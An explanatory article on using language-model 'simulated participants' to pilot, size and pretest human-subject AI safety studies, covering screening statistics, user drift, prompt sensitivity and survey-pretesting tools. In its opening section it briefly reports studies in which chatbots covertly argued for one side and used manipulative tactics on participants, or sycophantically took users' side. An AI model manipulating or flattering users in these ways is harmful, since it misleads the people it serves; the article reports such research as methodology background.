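# Using simulated participants to pilot and screen human-subject AI safety studies

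## What human-subject safety studies are and what a simulated pilot does

A human-subject AI safety study is an experiment in which people interact with an AI system so that researchers can measure a harm from the system or the effect of a safeguard. Some risks can only be studied this way. For example, to find out whether a chatbot manipulates people, researchers have to test whether it changes their minds. These experiments often take months and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so some researchers have proposed first running a simulated pilot, in which simulated participants take the place of people. Simulated participants are language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, that a researcher has prompted or trained to answer as a person in the study would. A research team can use the pilot to fix its materials, decide how many people to recruit, and choose which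 versions of the experiment to run with real people.

### The main kinds of study

Experiments on persuasion and manipulation measure whether talking to a model changes what people believe or do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports results from 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India who either discussed policy, finance or health with a model that was covertly arguing for one side, or read static information cards. The results show why researchers need to measure the effect on people as well as count bad behaviour in the model's output. In the policy conversations, a model instructed to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for a model with the same covert goal but no such instructions, yet the two did not differ significantly in how far they moved people.

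Uplift studies measure how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task, often a dangerous one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus. Half the novices could use language models, and the other half had only the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label for such studies because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

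Another group of studies examines how agreeable, helpful systems affect their users. Some study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a model that either had or hadn't been instructed to take their side. Reliance studies measure what people can still do without the tool. Zhao and Zhang (2026), writing in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reported on a controlled experiment by Berkeley, MIT, Oxford and other institutions. They wrote that people who had grown used to getting answers from an AI tool, after as little as ten minutes of use, gave up easily on problems when the researchers took it away. Researchers, including Kirk and colleagues (2025) and Fang and colleagues (2025), have also begun to run large experiments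 on emotional reliance.

Safeguard tests check whether a protective measure helps. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), all participants talked to the same manipulative agent, but only some saw annotations exposing its tactics.

### Why these studies are slow, costly and limited

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to research with people, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. One interviewee lost a grant and dropped a fully developed proposal for an experiment because it would have cost about $300,000. Another said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Interviewees also described ethics approvals that interrupted projects, and one had to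 recruit several times after scammers posed as qualified participants.

Results from one country do not always hold in another, which multiplies the cost of research. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a team probably has to run the study in each new country it wants to know about. Results can also go out of date, because even a careful trial can end up describing systems that people have stopped using. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 and appeared in February 2026. By November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, had reviewed the transcripts, found that the models had frequently given participants wrong advice, and reported that the accuracy of such advice had since risen.

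Ethics also limits these studies, whatever their budget. A researcher may not talk a participant into a ruinous investment to test whether a chatbot could do the same. The DeepMind team considered it indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment, so it invented the investment funds, food supplements and charities, and measured things like whether participants would give up part of a small bonus payment. Every participant then went through a debriefing with a compulsory quiz. This kind of experiment measures a mild stand-in for the harm that people worry about, and it still exposes thousands of people to attempted manipulation.

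### What a pilot is for, and the terms it needs

An ordinary pilot is a small first run with real people. According to an article from the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), pilots help researchers refine an intervention and judge whether its effect is large enough to justify a bigger study. Judging the effect is harder than it sounds, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose a team has built forty versions of a chatbot, each arguing for the same claim in a different way, and wants to know which versions shift users' beliefs. Participants rate their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100, chat for ten minutes, and rate it again. Each version is a *condition*. A control group chats with a bot about something unrelated. A version's *treatment effect* is the average change in its users' ratings minus the average change in the control group's. If users of version 12 move 7 points towards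 the claim on average and the control group moves 2, the treatment effect is 5 points.

Individuals vary a good deal around those averages. The *standard deviation*, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, measures this spread. Suppose it is 25 points here. Dividing the treatment effect by the standard deviation gives the *standardised effect size*, d, which in this case is 5/25 = 0.2. Researchers can use d to compare studies that used different scales. An effect of 0.2 is small but ordinary. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review of when simulated participants support valid conclusions, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note that many social science studies target correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, which translate to a d of about 0.2 to 0.75.

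*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance that a condition with no effect will look as though it has one. Under those two conventions, a comparison of two equal groups needs roughly

n ≈ 16 / d²

people in each group. For d = 0.2 that is 400 people, and forty versions plus a control group come to 16,400. If the true effect is half as large, the team needs four times as many.

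Suppose that ten of the forty versions shift beliefs by 5 points and the other thirty do nothing. With 400 people per group, the team should expect to detect about eight of the ten and miss two, which are *false negatives*. One or two of the thirty versions that do nothing will also pass the test by chance, and these are *false positives*. A pilot with 50 people per group has a power of only about 17%, so the team should expect to find one or two of the ten real effects, along with the same one or two false positives. Nearly half of the versions that looked promising would be false positives, and the pilot would still have used 2,050 people. Hullman and colleagues make the same point about human pilots in general. When a small study is used as a filter, a large share of the effects that pass may be false.

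Using a pilot as a filter this way is called *screening*. A false negative is a condition that researchers drop because the pilot showed no effect, even though it has an effect in people.

### Silicon samples

Simulated participants seem to offer a way around this arithmetic, since a team can generate thousands of responses to every version for very little money. The idea took its current form in 2023. Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents, compared its answers with those people's own, and called the result a *silicon sample*, a set of simulated participants that stands in for a sample of people. The economist John Horton made a related proposal that year. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, summarised it in a 2025 blog post as treating language models somewhat like economic models, which a researcher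 explores before an experiment to see what effects might turn up.

Researchers soon proposed using silicon samples to prepare for human studies. Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Science* that simulated participants could at least generate hypotheses to confirm later in people, and that they might be suitable for studying topics too risky or traumatic for human volunteers. Sarstedt, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to generate silicon samples*, reviewed 285 comparisons between silicon and human samples and found that agreement varied considerably by domain. They considered silicon samples most promising for pretests and pilots, where researchers try to catch errors before the main study.

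Bo and colleagues count simulations of human reactions among the methods that sacrifice validity to save time and money, and they worry that AI safety research already relies too heavily on such methods. How much this objection applies depends on how a team uses its simulated data.

### Replacing people, or deciding what to test on them

In *Simulating Subjects*, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) distinguished two strategies, which Hullman and colleagues then developed. In *validate-then-simulate*, researchers first check the simulator (the model together with its prompts and persona data) against some human results. If the results seem to match well, the researchers use simulated data in place of human data in related settings. The team with forty chatbots might test five versions on both people and the simulator, find that the results agree, and then publish simulated results for the other thirty-five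 as findings about people.

For that last step to be sound, two conditions have to hold. The model must not have met the study's materials, or others like them, in its training data; otherwise its success on the first five versions may be partly memory and will overstate how well it does on new ones. The second condition is harder to meet. Swapping simulated responses for human ones must leave intact the averages from which the researchers calculate their result. For a treatment effect this comes down to a simple sum:

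simulated effect = human effect + (simulator's average error in the condition − its average error in the control group)

A simulator's errors cancel out if they are the same in both groups, but even small errors can hide an effect if they differ between groups. In the version 12 example, users really move 7 points on a 100-point scale and the control group moves 2. If the simulator puts the first figure 2 points too low and the second 3 points too high, both come out at 5 and the effect disappears. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet an analysis using those labels produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

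The review concludes that checking a simulator on some cases cannot guarantee that its results will be accurate on others. The second condition is also somewhat circular, because a researcher who could be sure of meeting it would have little need for the simulation. Kozlowski and Evans themselves caution that simulations must still be validated against human data.

The other strategy, *simulate-then-validate*, relies much less on the simulator. Researchers use the simulation only to decide what to test, then draw their conclusions from human participants. Statistical calibration, which combines human and simulated responses into one corrected estimate, is a separate approach. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the weaknesses of simulation in their position paper, but argue that language models can already be used for this kind of pilot and exploratory work.

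Piloting and screening both belong to simulate-then-validate, and they have three uses:

- Pretesting materials: finding questions, instructions or stimuli that participants would misread.
- Sizing the study: estimating the likely effect and the spread of responses, and from these the number of people to recruit.
- Choosing conditions: deciding which of the forty versions go on to real participants and which the team drops.

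In *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), Luke Hewitt, a Stanford researcher who has compared language models' predictions with the results of past experiments, argues that trust in the model is less important when it only helps to select conditions or word a question. For wording this seems right, since people still answer the question and a bad revision has a fair chance of showing up in their answers. A poor guess about sample size can also be detected from the human data, which will show how much responses varied and how precise the estimates are.

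Choosing conditions is different because the human study can catch only some of the simulator's mistakes. Hullman and colleagues worry mostly about false positives here, since language models tend to overstate effects, and the human study exists to catch those. If the simulator wrongly favours version 12, the team wastes a few hundred participants but discovers the error. However, no participant ever talks to version 12 if the simulator wrongly rejects it, so the human data can't reveal that mistake.

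## Building a simulated sample and running a study on it

A simulated pilot has the same stages as an experiment with people, except that the researcher must also construct the participants. Choices at each stage can make a useless condition look effective or hide a real effect.

### From a protocol to a prompt

The researcher first chooses a model. Most simulations use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests and hold conversations. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Intervention* that such models can give too narrow a range of answers and agree too readily. Some evidence suggests that base models, which have only learned to predict text, have less of this problem.

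The *persona* comes next. It describes the person the model should answer as. The simplest personas list demographics such as age, sex and education. Others use a real person's survey history. For example, *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) gave models some of a person's answers and asked them to infer the rest. The most detailed personas use a life story or an interview transcript, as in the simulations of 1,000 people by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024).

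Adding detail to personas does not always make a simulation more accurate. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) simulated shoppers deciding whether to buy a product at a given price. They started with 14 demographic variables and added psychological and financial traits to reach 30. The error fell at first, then rose. They attribute this to the model giving too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they told simulated shoppers the price of a competing drink, the shoppers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never if it cost more. Similarly, a simulated participant whose persona mentions distrust of chatbots might overreact to a chatbot.

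The researcher then turns the protocol into text. In the forty-chatbot example, a simulated participant has no sense of how long a ten-minute chat lasts, so the team has to choose a number of messages instead, perhaps six from each side. The prompt for the final rating could look like this, with the parts in braces filled in by the team's software:

> Answer as this person would: {age}, {sex}, {education}, {region}.
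>
> Before the conversation, this person rated their agreement with the claim "{claim}" at {first rating} out of 100.
>
> They then had this conversation with a chatbot: {transcript}
>
> How much does this person agree with the claim now? Reply with one whole number from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

Only the transcript should differ between the forty versions and the control.

Assigning conditions is easier with simulated participants than with people. A person who has talked to version 12 can't forget it before trying version 13, so researchers normally assign each person to one version at random. The same simulated persona can start fresh in all 41 groups. This looks like an ideal comparison because every group contains exactly the same personas.

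### The conversation loop

In an interactive study, the simulated participant talks with a chatbot before giving a final rating. The software sends the chatbot's message to the simulator along with the persona and the conversation so far. The simulator writes the participant's reply, the chatbot answers it, and this repeats until the conversation reaches the message limit or the simulated participant leaves. The chatbot should see only the conversation, since it wouldn't have a persona description in a study with real people. Each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so an unrealistic reply early on can change the rest of the conversation.

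A researcher can test one step of this loop by taking a real conversation and asking the simulator to write only the next message. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) did this with chatbot logs. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant challenged a position they had stated, compared with 8.2% after it endorsed one. A GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude models came closer to the human difference. A team that used only the first simulator could wrongly conclude that people push back as often when a chatbot endorses their position as when it challenges it.

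### Collecting and averaging the answers

A single number is the easiest answer to analyse, but it doesn't show how uncertain the simulator's output is. To get a distribution, a researcher can ask the same question many times, as Gui and Toubia did with 50 draws for each product and price, or read the probability that the model assigns to each option. Free text preserves more detail, but someone has to code it. Huang used another model to label pushback, which identified only about 45% of the disagreements in a public test set.

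If a team samples each of 100 personas 50 times, it has 5,000 responses but still only 100 simulated participants, so it should average each persona's responses before analyzing them. It should also count refusals and unusable answers in every condition. Some simulators' answers barely vary. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) reports an experiment on simulated shoppers in which the smallest model always answered "yes", so no message could have appeared to work better than another.

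### When the treatment changes the participant

Using the same personas in every group doesn't guarantee that the groups contain the same simulated people. A persona leaves out almost everything about a person, and the model fills the gaps from the whole prompt, including the treatment.

Gui and Toubia showed this with 40 grocery products, each at 11 prices. They asked a model playing a shopper what the product had cost last time. As they raised the current price, the model reported higher past prices and higher prices for competing products. Expensive products usually do have high past prices and expensive competitors, but an experiment should change only the current price. The error also affected simulated purchases. Simulated demand first rose and then fell as the price increased, while demand among 991 real people fell.

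Lin and colleagues describe the same problem as *user drift*. Let A be the condition, L the traits stated in the persona, and X the traits left unstated. Randomisation makes the unstated traits equally common in both groups of a human experiment:

P(X | A = 1, L) = P(X | A = 0, L)

In a simulation this equality can fail, because the model has learned from a world in which different kinds of people encounter different things. The result then mixes two quantities:

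simulated effect = effect with the same people in both groups + difference caused by the change in people

Suppose version 12 argues with technical statistics and moves real people by 5 points. The model might write the replies of a trained sceptic, who would have ended up 5 points lower after any conversation. The simulated effect is then 5 − 5 = 0, and the team drops a version that works. Drift in the other direction, toward people who would have ended up higher after any conversation, would make a useless version look persuasive.

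To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask simulated participants about *negative control outcomes*, which are things the treatment can't change, such as race or citizenship. In the forty-chatbot study, the team could ask about education after the conversation, if the persona didn't already state it. If 40% of simulated participants report a degree in the control group and 60% do so after talking to version 12, the two groups contain different people. The researchers measure the gap with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. In this example, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, on a scale from 0 for identical groups to 1 for no overlap. Small samples produce some distance by chance.

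Lin and colleagues tested six models on a political survey question that followed a leading statement, and on conversations with an assistant that was biased for or against a book or film. Drift appeared in all three settings, though two of the older and smaller models showed very little in the film conversations. They suspect that models better at inferring context drift more. If so, a stronger model won't necessarily solve the problem, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only two models in one setting.

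To try to reduce drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated participants further questions after each condition, pick one set of answers at random for each persona, add it to the persona, and rerun every condition. Adding general traits such as region and income sometimes increased drift in the survey, while adding answers to questions closely related to the treatment and outcome usually reduced it. Estimated effects changed during the early rounds and then stabilized. Lin and colleagues didn't compare the adjusted effects with those in a human experiment, so a stable estimate could still be wrong.

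### Telling the simulator about the experiment

Gui and Toubia instead propose telling the model about the experimental design. Their standard prompt asked it to act as a customer. The revised prompt explained that the survey drew the price at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the randomisation. This reduced the error in every model they tried, by amounts ranging from 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still large. The revised prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from explaining the design.

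Explaining the study's design to the model makes an older problem harder to avoid. Researchers usually hide the design from human participants because people who guess the hypothesis may behave as they think the researcher wants. A language model's training data probably includes many descriptions of persuasion experiments, so the model may recognise one and reproduce the expected result. That could help when the expectation is right. But if an unusual version worked for reasons the published literature doesn't anticipate, the simulator would tend to rank it low, and the team might screen it out. Gui and Toubia's prompt explained the randomisation without stating a hypothesis, which seems a sensible compromise. A team could run the pilot with and without the explanation and see whether the same versions fail.

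### Wording, order and model version

Small changes in wording can also create false effects. Helm and Priebe asked simulated shoppers about sneakers and boots using many paraphrases of each message. As a check, they split the sneaker paraphrases into two halves and compared them. There was no real difference between the halves, but with 50 personas a standard test detected one more than half the time for most models, instead of the expected 5%. The test assumes that personas respond independently, but a particular phrase often shifts many of their responses in the same direction. Helm and Priebe's alternative test compares results across paraphrases and kept false positives close to 5%.

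Too few wordings can hide a real difference as well. With a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, running five paraphrases 20 times each detected the sneaker–boot difference in 49% of trials. Running 20 paraphrases five times each took the same number of queries and detected it in every trial. A team screening chatbots should therefore write each version's instructions in several ways before adding repeats.

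The order of the answer options can also affect the results. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the response scale changed a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. On the 100-point scale in the chatbot example, that would be 20 points, four times the effect of version 12. The paper reversed the scale for half the responses to address this. A constant shift would cancel when the team subtracts the control group, but order can change the treatment effect itself. In a housing experiment, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that whether nearby or distant housing was asked about first significantly changed the main estimate in four models. The change among people was close to zero, although the paper didn't directly test whether the models were more sensitive than people.

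Earlier answers can affect later ones, and *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that the effect varies with the model, its release and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The prompt for the forty-chatbot study includes the participant's first rating, so a simulator might stay near that rating, which would hide any persuasion. Running part of the pilot without the first rating would show whether this happens.

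Changing the model can reverse a result. Helm and Priebe found that an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model favoured sneakers while a Qwen model of the same size favoured boots. Providers also change models without announcing it, and according to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), studies of simulated respondents usually report only one version of each model.

Some changes matter little. *LLMs as survey respondents* found only small differences between several ways of telling a model to answer consistently. Its personas already included half of a real person's answers, which may have left the instructions less to influence.

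### How far the analyst's choices move the result

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured the combined effect of these choices. He simulated the same 85 people with 252 configurations, varying the model, its temperature (a setting for randomness) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and whether the model saw the questions together or separately. The correlation between two psychological scales was 0.26 in the human data but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across configurations. The closest configuration gave 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

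With only 85 people, the human correlation is uncertain. When Cummins split the human data in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulated results differed from a human half. This makes it hard to say which configuration was right, but it doesn't explain why configurations simulating the same people disagreed so much. The full range of results remained even among configurations with the temperature set to zero, where repeated answers should vary least.

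Cummins also used 66 configurations to rerun part of the 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues that introduced silicon samples. The original simulation had reproduced the pattern of associations in a US election survey with a correlation of 0.72. Among the 53 configurations that gave usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Configurations that did well on one measure often did poorly on another, so a team can't rely on the best settings from an earlier paper.

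Both of Cummins's studies concern associations between survey answers, so they don't show how much a treatment effect would vary between configurations in a chatbot experiment. But they give a strong reason not to drop a version just because it failed under one configuration. Cummins recommends that researchers choose the purpose, the human benchmark and the measure of success in advance, and report results for all plausible configurations.

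### Protocols that others can rerun

Rerunning a pilot with different settings is much easier if the study is written as a program. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a system that separates a study's procedure from its participants. The program interacts with participants only through two commands. *Show* presents information, and *Ask* poses a question and collects the answer. Ordinary Python code assigns conditions, repeats rounds and calculates results. A researcher can therefore replace the model or the personas without changing the protocol.

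By default, simulated participants retain what they have seen and answered, but a researcher can also ask a question without adding it to this memory. In the forty-chatbot study, the team could use this option to check for drift by asking about education without affecting the final rating.

The system can also reconstruct a study from a published paper, flagging missing or conflicting details for a researcher to resolve. Twelve social scientists each tried it on a study they knew well. It flagged 98 issues in total, and reviewing each study took about 20 minutes. All twelve completed the process and wanted to use the tool before collecting human data. Their review tested whether the tool was useful, but not whether simulated results matched human ones. The tool handles only text-based studies, which rules out physical laboratory work such as the virus-production tasks in the uplift trial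 by Hong and colleagues.

### What a pilot must record

Liu and colleagues' software saves each participant's configuration, the text it received, the raw output and the answer extracted from it. Someone trying to interpret a screening result would need the following:

- Model: the exact version, the date of the run, the temperature or reasoning effort, and any extra training. Huang couldn't fix the versions of his simulators because he reached them through an outside service, and a pilot with the same problem should report it.
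- Personas: where they came from, every trait they included, how many there were, and how often the team sampled each one.
- Prompts: the full text, all paraphrases, the order of questions and options, and anything the simulator learned about the design.
- Conversations: each chatbot's instructions, what each side could see, the message limit, and the rule for ending early.
- Answers: the raw output, the method for turning it into scores, and the number of refusals in each condition.
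- Drift checks: the negative control questions and their results for each condition.
- Decisions: every configuration the team tried, including those it abandoned, and the threshold for dropping a version, which the team should set before seeing any results.
- Dropped versions: the complete chatbot and its simulated transcripts, so that someone can still test it on people later.

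## Pretesting questions, instructions and stimuli

The least risky use of a simulated sample is to look for faults in a study's materials before people see them. If people can read a question in two ways, or can't find their answer among the options, the team may not find out until it has paid for the data. Researchers normally look for these faults with expert review, a small pilot, or *cognitive interviews*, in which an interviewer asks a few people to explain how they understood each question. Simulated participants can provide comments earlier and more cheaply. The risk is low because a false alarm takes the researcher some time to read and doesn't lead the team to drop a condition.

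### How UnexpectedParrots works

*UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for misreadings in the reasoning of simulated participants. The researcher supplies a study plan containing the research question, survey questions, instructions, target population and any stimuli, such as posts or transcripts. A language model converts the plan into a structured study, which reveals some faults. The software stops if the plan describes a stimulus but doesn't include it. It also flags any follow-up question that depends on a free-text answer, because no simple rule could determine which participants should see it.

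The software then creates 50 personas from the target population. A model adds a short life story to each one without seeing the study, so that the story doesn't hint at an answer. Some personas are designed to fall outside the survey's answer options. One is a Japanese tatami maker who learned his trade as an apprentice, which tests whether the education question has an option that fits him.

Each persona answers one question at a time and can see its three previous answers. Before answering, the model writes a *reasoning trace*, in which it interprets the question and weighs the options. Hazra and colleagues used an open model, GLM-5.2, because it exposes this text. If no option fits, the persona has to note the problem and choose the closest option.

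For each question, a second model receives all the answers and traces, the personas' demographics, and a list of 18 common design faults. It looks for differences in how the personas interpreted the question and quotes the traces as evidence. One survey question asked how often people had encountered AI-generated misinformation in the past 30 days. Personas who knew little about AI reasoned that they might not recognise it, and tended to answer "Not sure". Those who knew a lot reasoned that they would spot it, and tended to answer "Often". The question was therefore measuring confidence in detecting AI-generated misinformation rather than exposure to it. The answers alone did not reveal this, because their distribution looked ordinary.

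The researcher accepts, rejects or comments on each criticism, and the tool rewrites the questions accordingly. In this case, it suggested asking about misinformation that people *suspected* came from AI. The tool also proposes questions that the study left out.

### What the evaluation found

Hazra and colleagues tried the tool on one of their own surveys, which had 112 questions after they split up the grids. They compared it with a pilot of six people, each paid $25 to answer and criticise every question, and with a chat model that reviewed the draft without any simulation. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 (wrong) to 3 (serious enough to compromise the results). The average was 2.44 for the simulation, 2.31 for the chat model and 1.53 for the human pilot.

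The difference between the two AI methods was not significant, but the simulation found more faults. It raised 49 faults rated 2 or 3 that the chat model missed, while the chat model raised 11 that the simulation missed. Some of this advantage may have come from the newer model rather than the simulated participants, because the tool wrote its criticisms with Claude Opus 4.8 and the comparison used Opus 4.6. The tool's own developers rated the criticisms by whether they seemed reasonable, and nobody checked whether the 49 faults led real respondents to misread the questions. Written comments from six online workers are also a weak substitute for cognitive interviews.

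Twelve other researchers then tested the tool on their own studies. It produced 521 criticisms, and the researchers lowered its severity ratings about four times as often as they raised them. They used 48.5% of the criticisms of existing questions and 57.5% of the suggestions for new ones. Of the 11 who reported on their experience, seven thought many or most of the criticisms identified real problems. Five said they spent more time than they would have spent reviewing the study without the tool, and four said they spent less.

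The best evidence that the tool finds real faults comes from a survey of women in Ethiopia. Women who had just said they didn't own a phone were still asked whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The reasoning generated for a persona without a phone was that none of the options fitted and "No" was the closest. The researcher had recently found and fixed similar problems during fieldwork.

### Reading the answers instead of the reasoning

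Most simulated pilots use simulated participants' answers to predict a study's results. Hazra and colleagues point out that if people misread a question, such a pilot can at best predict how they will answer the question as they misread it.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested how well simulated answers can guide the choice of questions. They simulated 1,271 Baltimore residents and registered predictions for 22 questions before real residents answered them in a 2026 survey. The simulation put the questions in roughly the right order by average answer, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Ten of the questions had already appeared in the 2024 survey, but the correlation was 0.80 among the other twelve. A team could use such a ranking to spot questions that nearly everyone will answer at one end of the scale. The simulation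 was worse at predicting which questions would produce varied answers. That correlation was 0.31, below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. A question with a well-predicted average could also still mean different things to different people, and Bafna and colleagues note that they didn't test whether simulated respondents can reveal comprehension problems.

### Faults that a simulated pretest can look for

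In the forty-chatbot study, a team could use a simulated pretest to check for:

- Ambiguous items. If the final question asks whether the chatbot was "reliable", some personas may take this to mean accurate and others may take it to mean that it never crashed.
- Broken branching, where the survey sends people to questions that don't apply to them, as with the SIM card. The personas don't have to be realistic for this, as long as they cover every route through the survey.
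- Reverse-coded items. Questionnaires often include statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I trusted the chatbot" and "I doubted what it told me". If a persona that plainly trusts the chatbot gets a low trust score, the analysis code may have failed to flip the second item.
- Failed manipulation checks. A manipulation check asks whether participants noticed the treatment. If simulated participants say they saw no warning, the software may not have shown it to them. If they say they saw it, the team learns little, because the warning was in the prompt.
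- Leaked hypotheses. The team can ask each persona what the study is about and which words gave it away. A model may recognise the type of experiment and guess correctly when people wouldn't.

Most measured detection rates are for ordinary survey questions. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) reports a test on 20 questions with planted problems and seven control questions from the European Social Survey. The best method, a guided imitation of a cognitive interview, found 75% of the planted problems with few false alarms. Checking a 20-question survey took less than an hour and cost a few dollars. Open-weight models found more of the problems but were much worse at telling flawed questions from sound ones. The simulated interviews and a simpler imitation of expert review found different kinds of problems, which is a reason to run both.

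Detection rates can be much lower on faults that nobody planted. In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) had models apply a 27-item checklist to 118 draft questions. The study used no simulated participants, so it measures only how well models recognise faults. GPT-4 flagged an average of 22% of the problems that an expert flagged, compared with 37% for the students who had written the questions. It often missed double-barrelled questions, which ask two things at once, and wording that implied a socially acceptable answer. On a subset of 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 62% of the problems likely to bias answers, compared with 21% for GPT-4. The expert benchmark is itself uncertain, since pairs of experts disagreed on about 28% of decisions.

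No published work seems to report detection rates for reverse-coded items or manipulation checks, though both matter a great deal in experiments on persuasion and warnings.

### Small rewordings that change the meaning

A pretest should also show whether a revision has fixed the fault. This requires the simulator to be sensitive to small changes in wording that change the meaning.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 short moral scenarios from an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 had matched human ratings almost perfectly. They changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. For example, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people in the US to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical)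 to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each, including Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

| Rater | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
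| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, but GPT-4o-mini rated both at about 3.8.

All four models are well behind those available in late 2026, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer errors with negations and opposites. Some of the scenarios were also bizarre, including one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would make the same mistake on an ordinary survey. But they do show that a model can match human answers almost perfectly on familiar wording and still fail on new wording. A simulator with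 this weakness could miss the difference between a statement and its reverse-coded partner, or respond to a corrected question as if it were the old one. A team can check for this by writing a few pairs of questions that differ by one crucial word and seeing whether the simulator's answers change.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models should not replace participants, but they still consider them useful for pilot testing and refining materials.

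### Skimming, ignorance and embarrassment

Other faults come from how people behave during a study, and a simulator is likely to miss these however well it handles the wording. People get tired, skim and click the wrong button. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers count the absence of fatigue as an advantage of simulation because it allows longer questionnaires. In a pretest it is a drawback, because the team needs to find out whether the questionnaire is too long. The reasoning traces in UnexpectedParrots had a median length of 430 words per question. At that rate, one simulated participant would produce about 48,000 words over the 112-question survey.

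Giving a persona less education may not solve this. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) reports that personas differed plausibly in their preferences but did not reason differently on multi-step problems. Complicated instructions could therefore seem equally clear to a simulated lawyer and a simulated school-leaver.

Simulated participants can also know too much. Bafna and colleagues' simulation predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about the Baltimore neighbourhood of Homeland, but 56% of real respondents said they knew nothing about it. In an AI safety study, a simulator might fail to reveal that many people don't know what a "language model" is.

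Embarrassment is hard to detect for a related reason. For the Ethiopian survey, UnexpectedParrots suggested asking women about their household's main source of income. The researcher, who had local knowledge, explained that respondents might never answer this truthfully and asked for a more indirect question. Claude's better results on Roberts and colleagues' checklist suggest that newer models can sometimes recognise a sensitive question. A team should therefore ask the model directly whether a question is sensitive instead of waiting for a persona to seem uncomfortable.

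### Why finding some faults may be enough

Even a sensible reasoning trace may not explain the model's answer. Hazra and colleagues accept that traces are often unfaithful in this sense, but argue that it matters little here. If a trace shows that a question has a second plausible reading, the researcher can confirm the ambiguity by reading the question, even if the persona and its answer are inaccurate. One researcher complained that the simulated Indian participants seemed to come from the 1980s, yet still thought the criticisms were sound.

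This is a good argument for using simulated pretests, because the researcher judges every fault they turn up. The argument depends on the researcher judging well, though, and 10 of the 11 who gave feedback had some concern that less experienced colleagues would accept criticisms too readily. Reviewing the reported faults also doesn't reveal the ones that the simulation misses. If a team skips testing with people because the simulation found no faults, the missed ones will end up in the main study.

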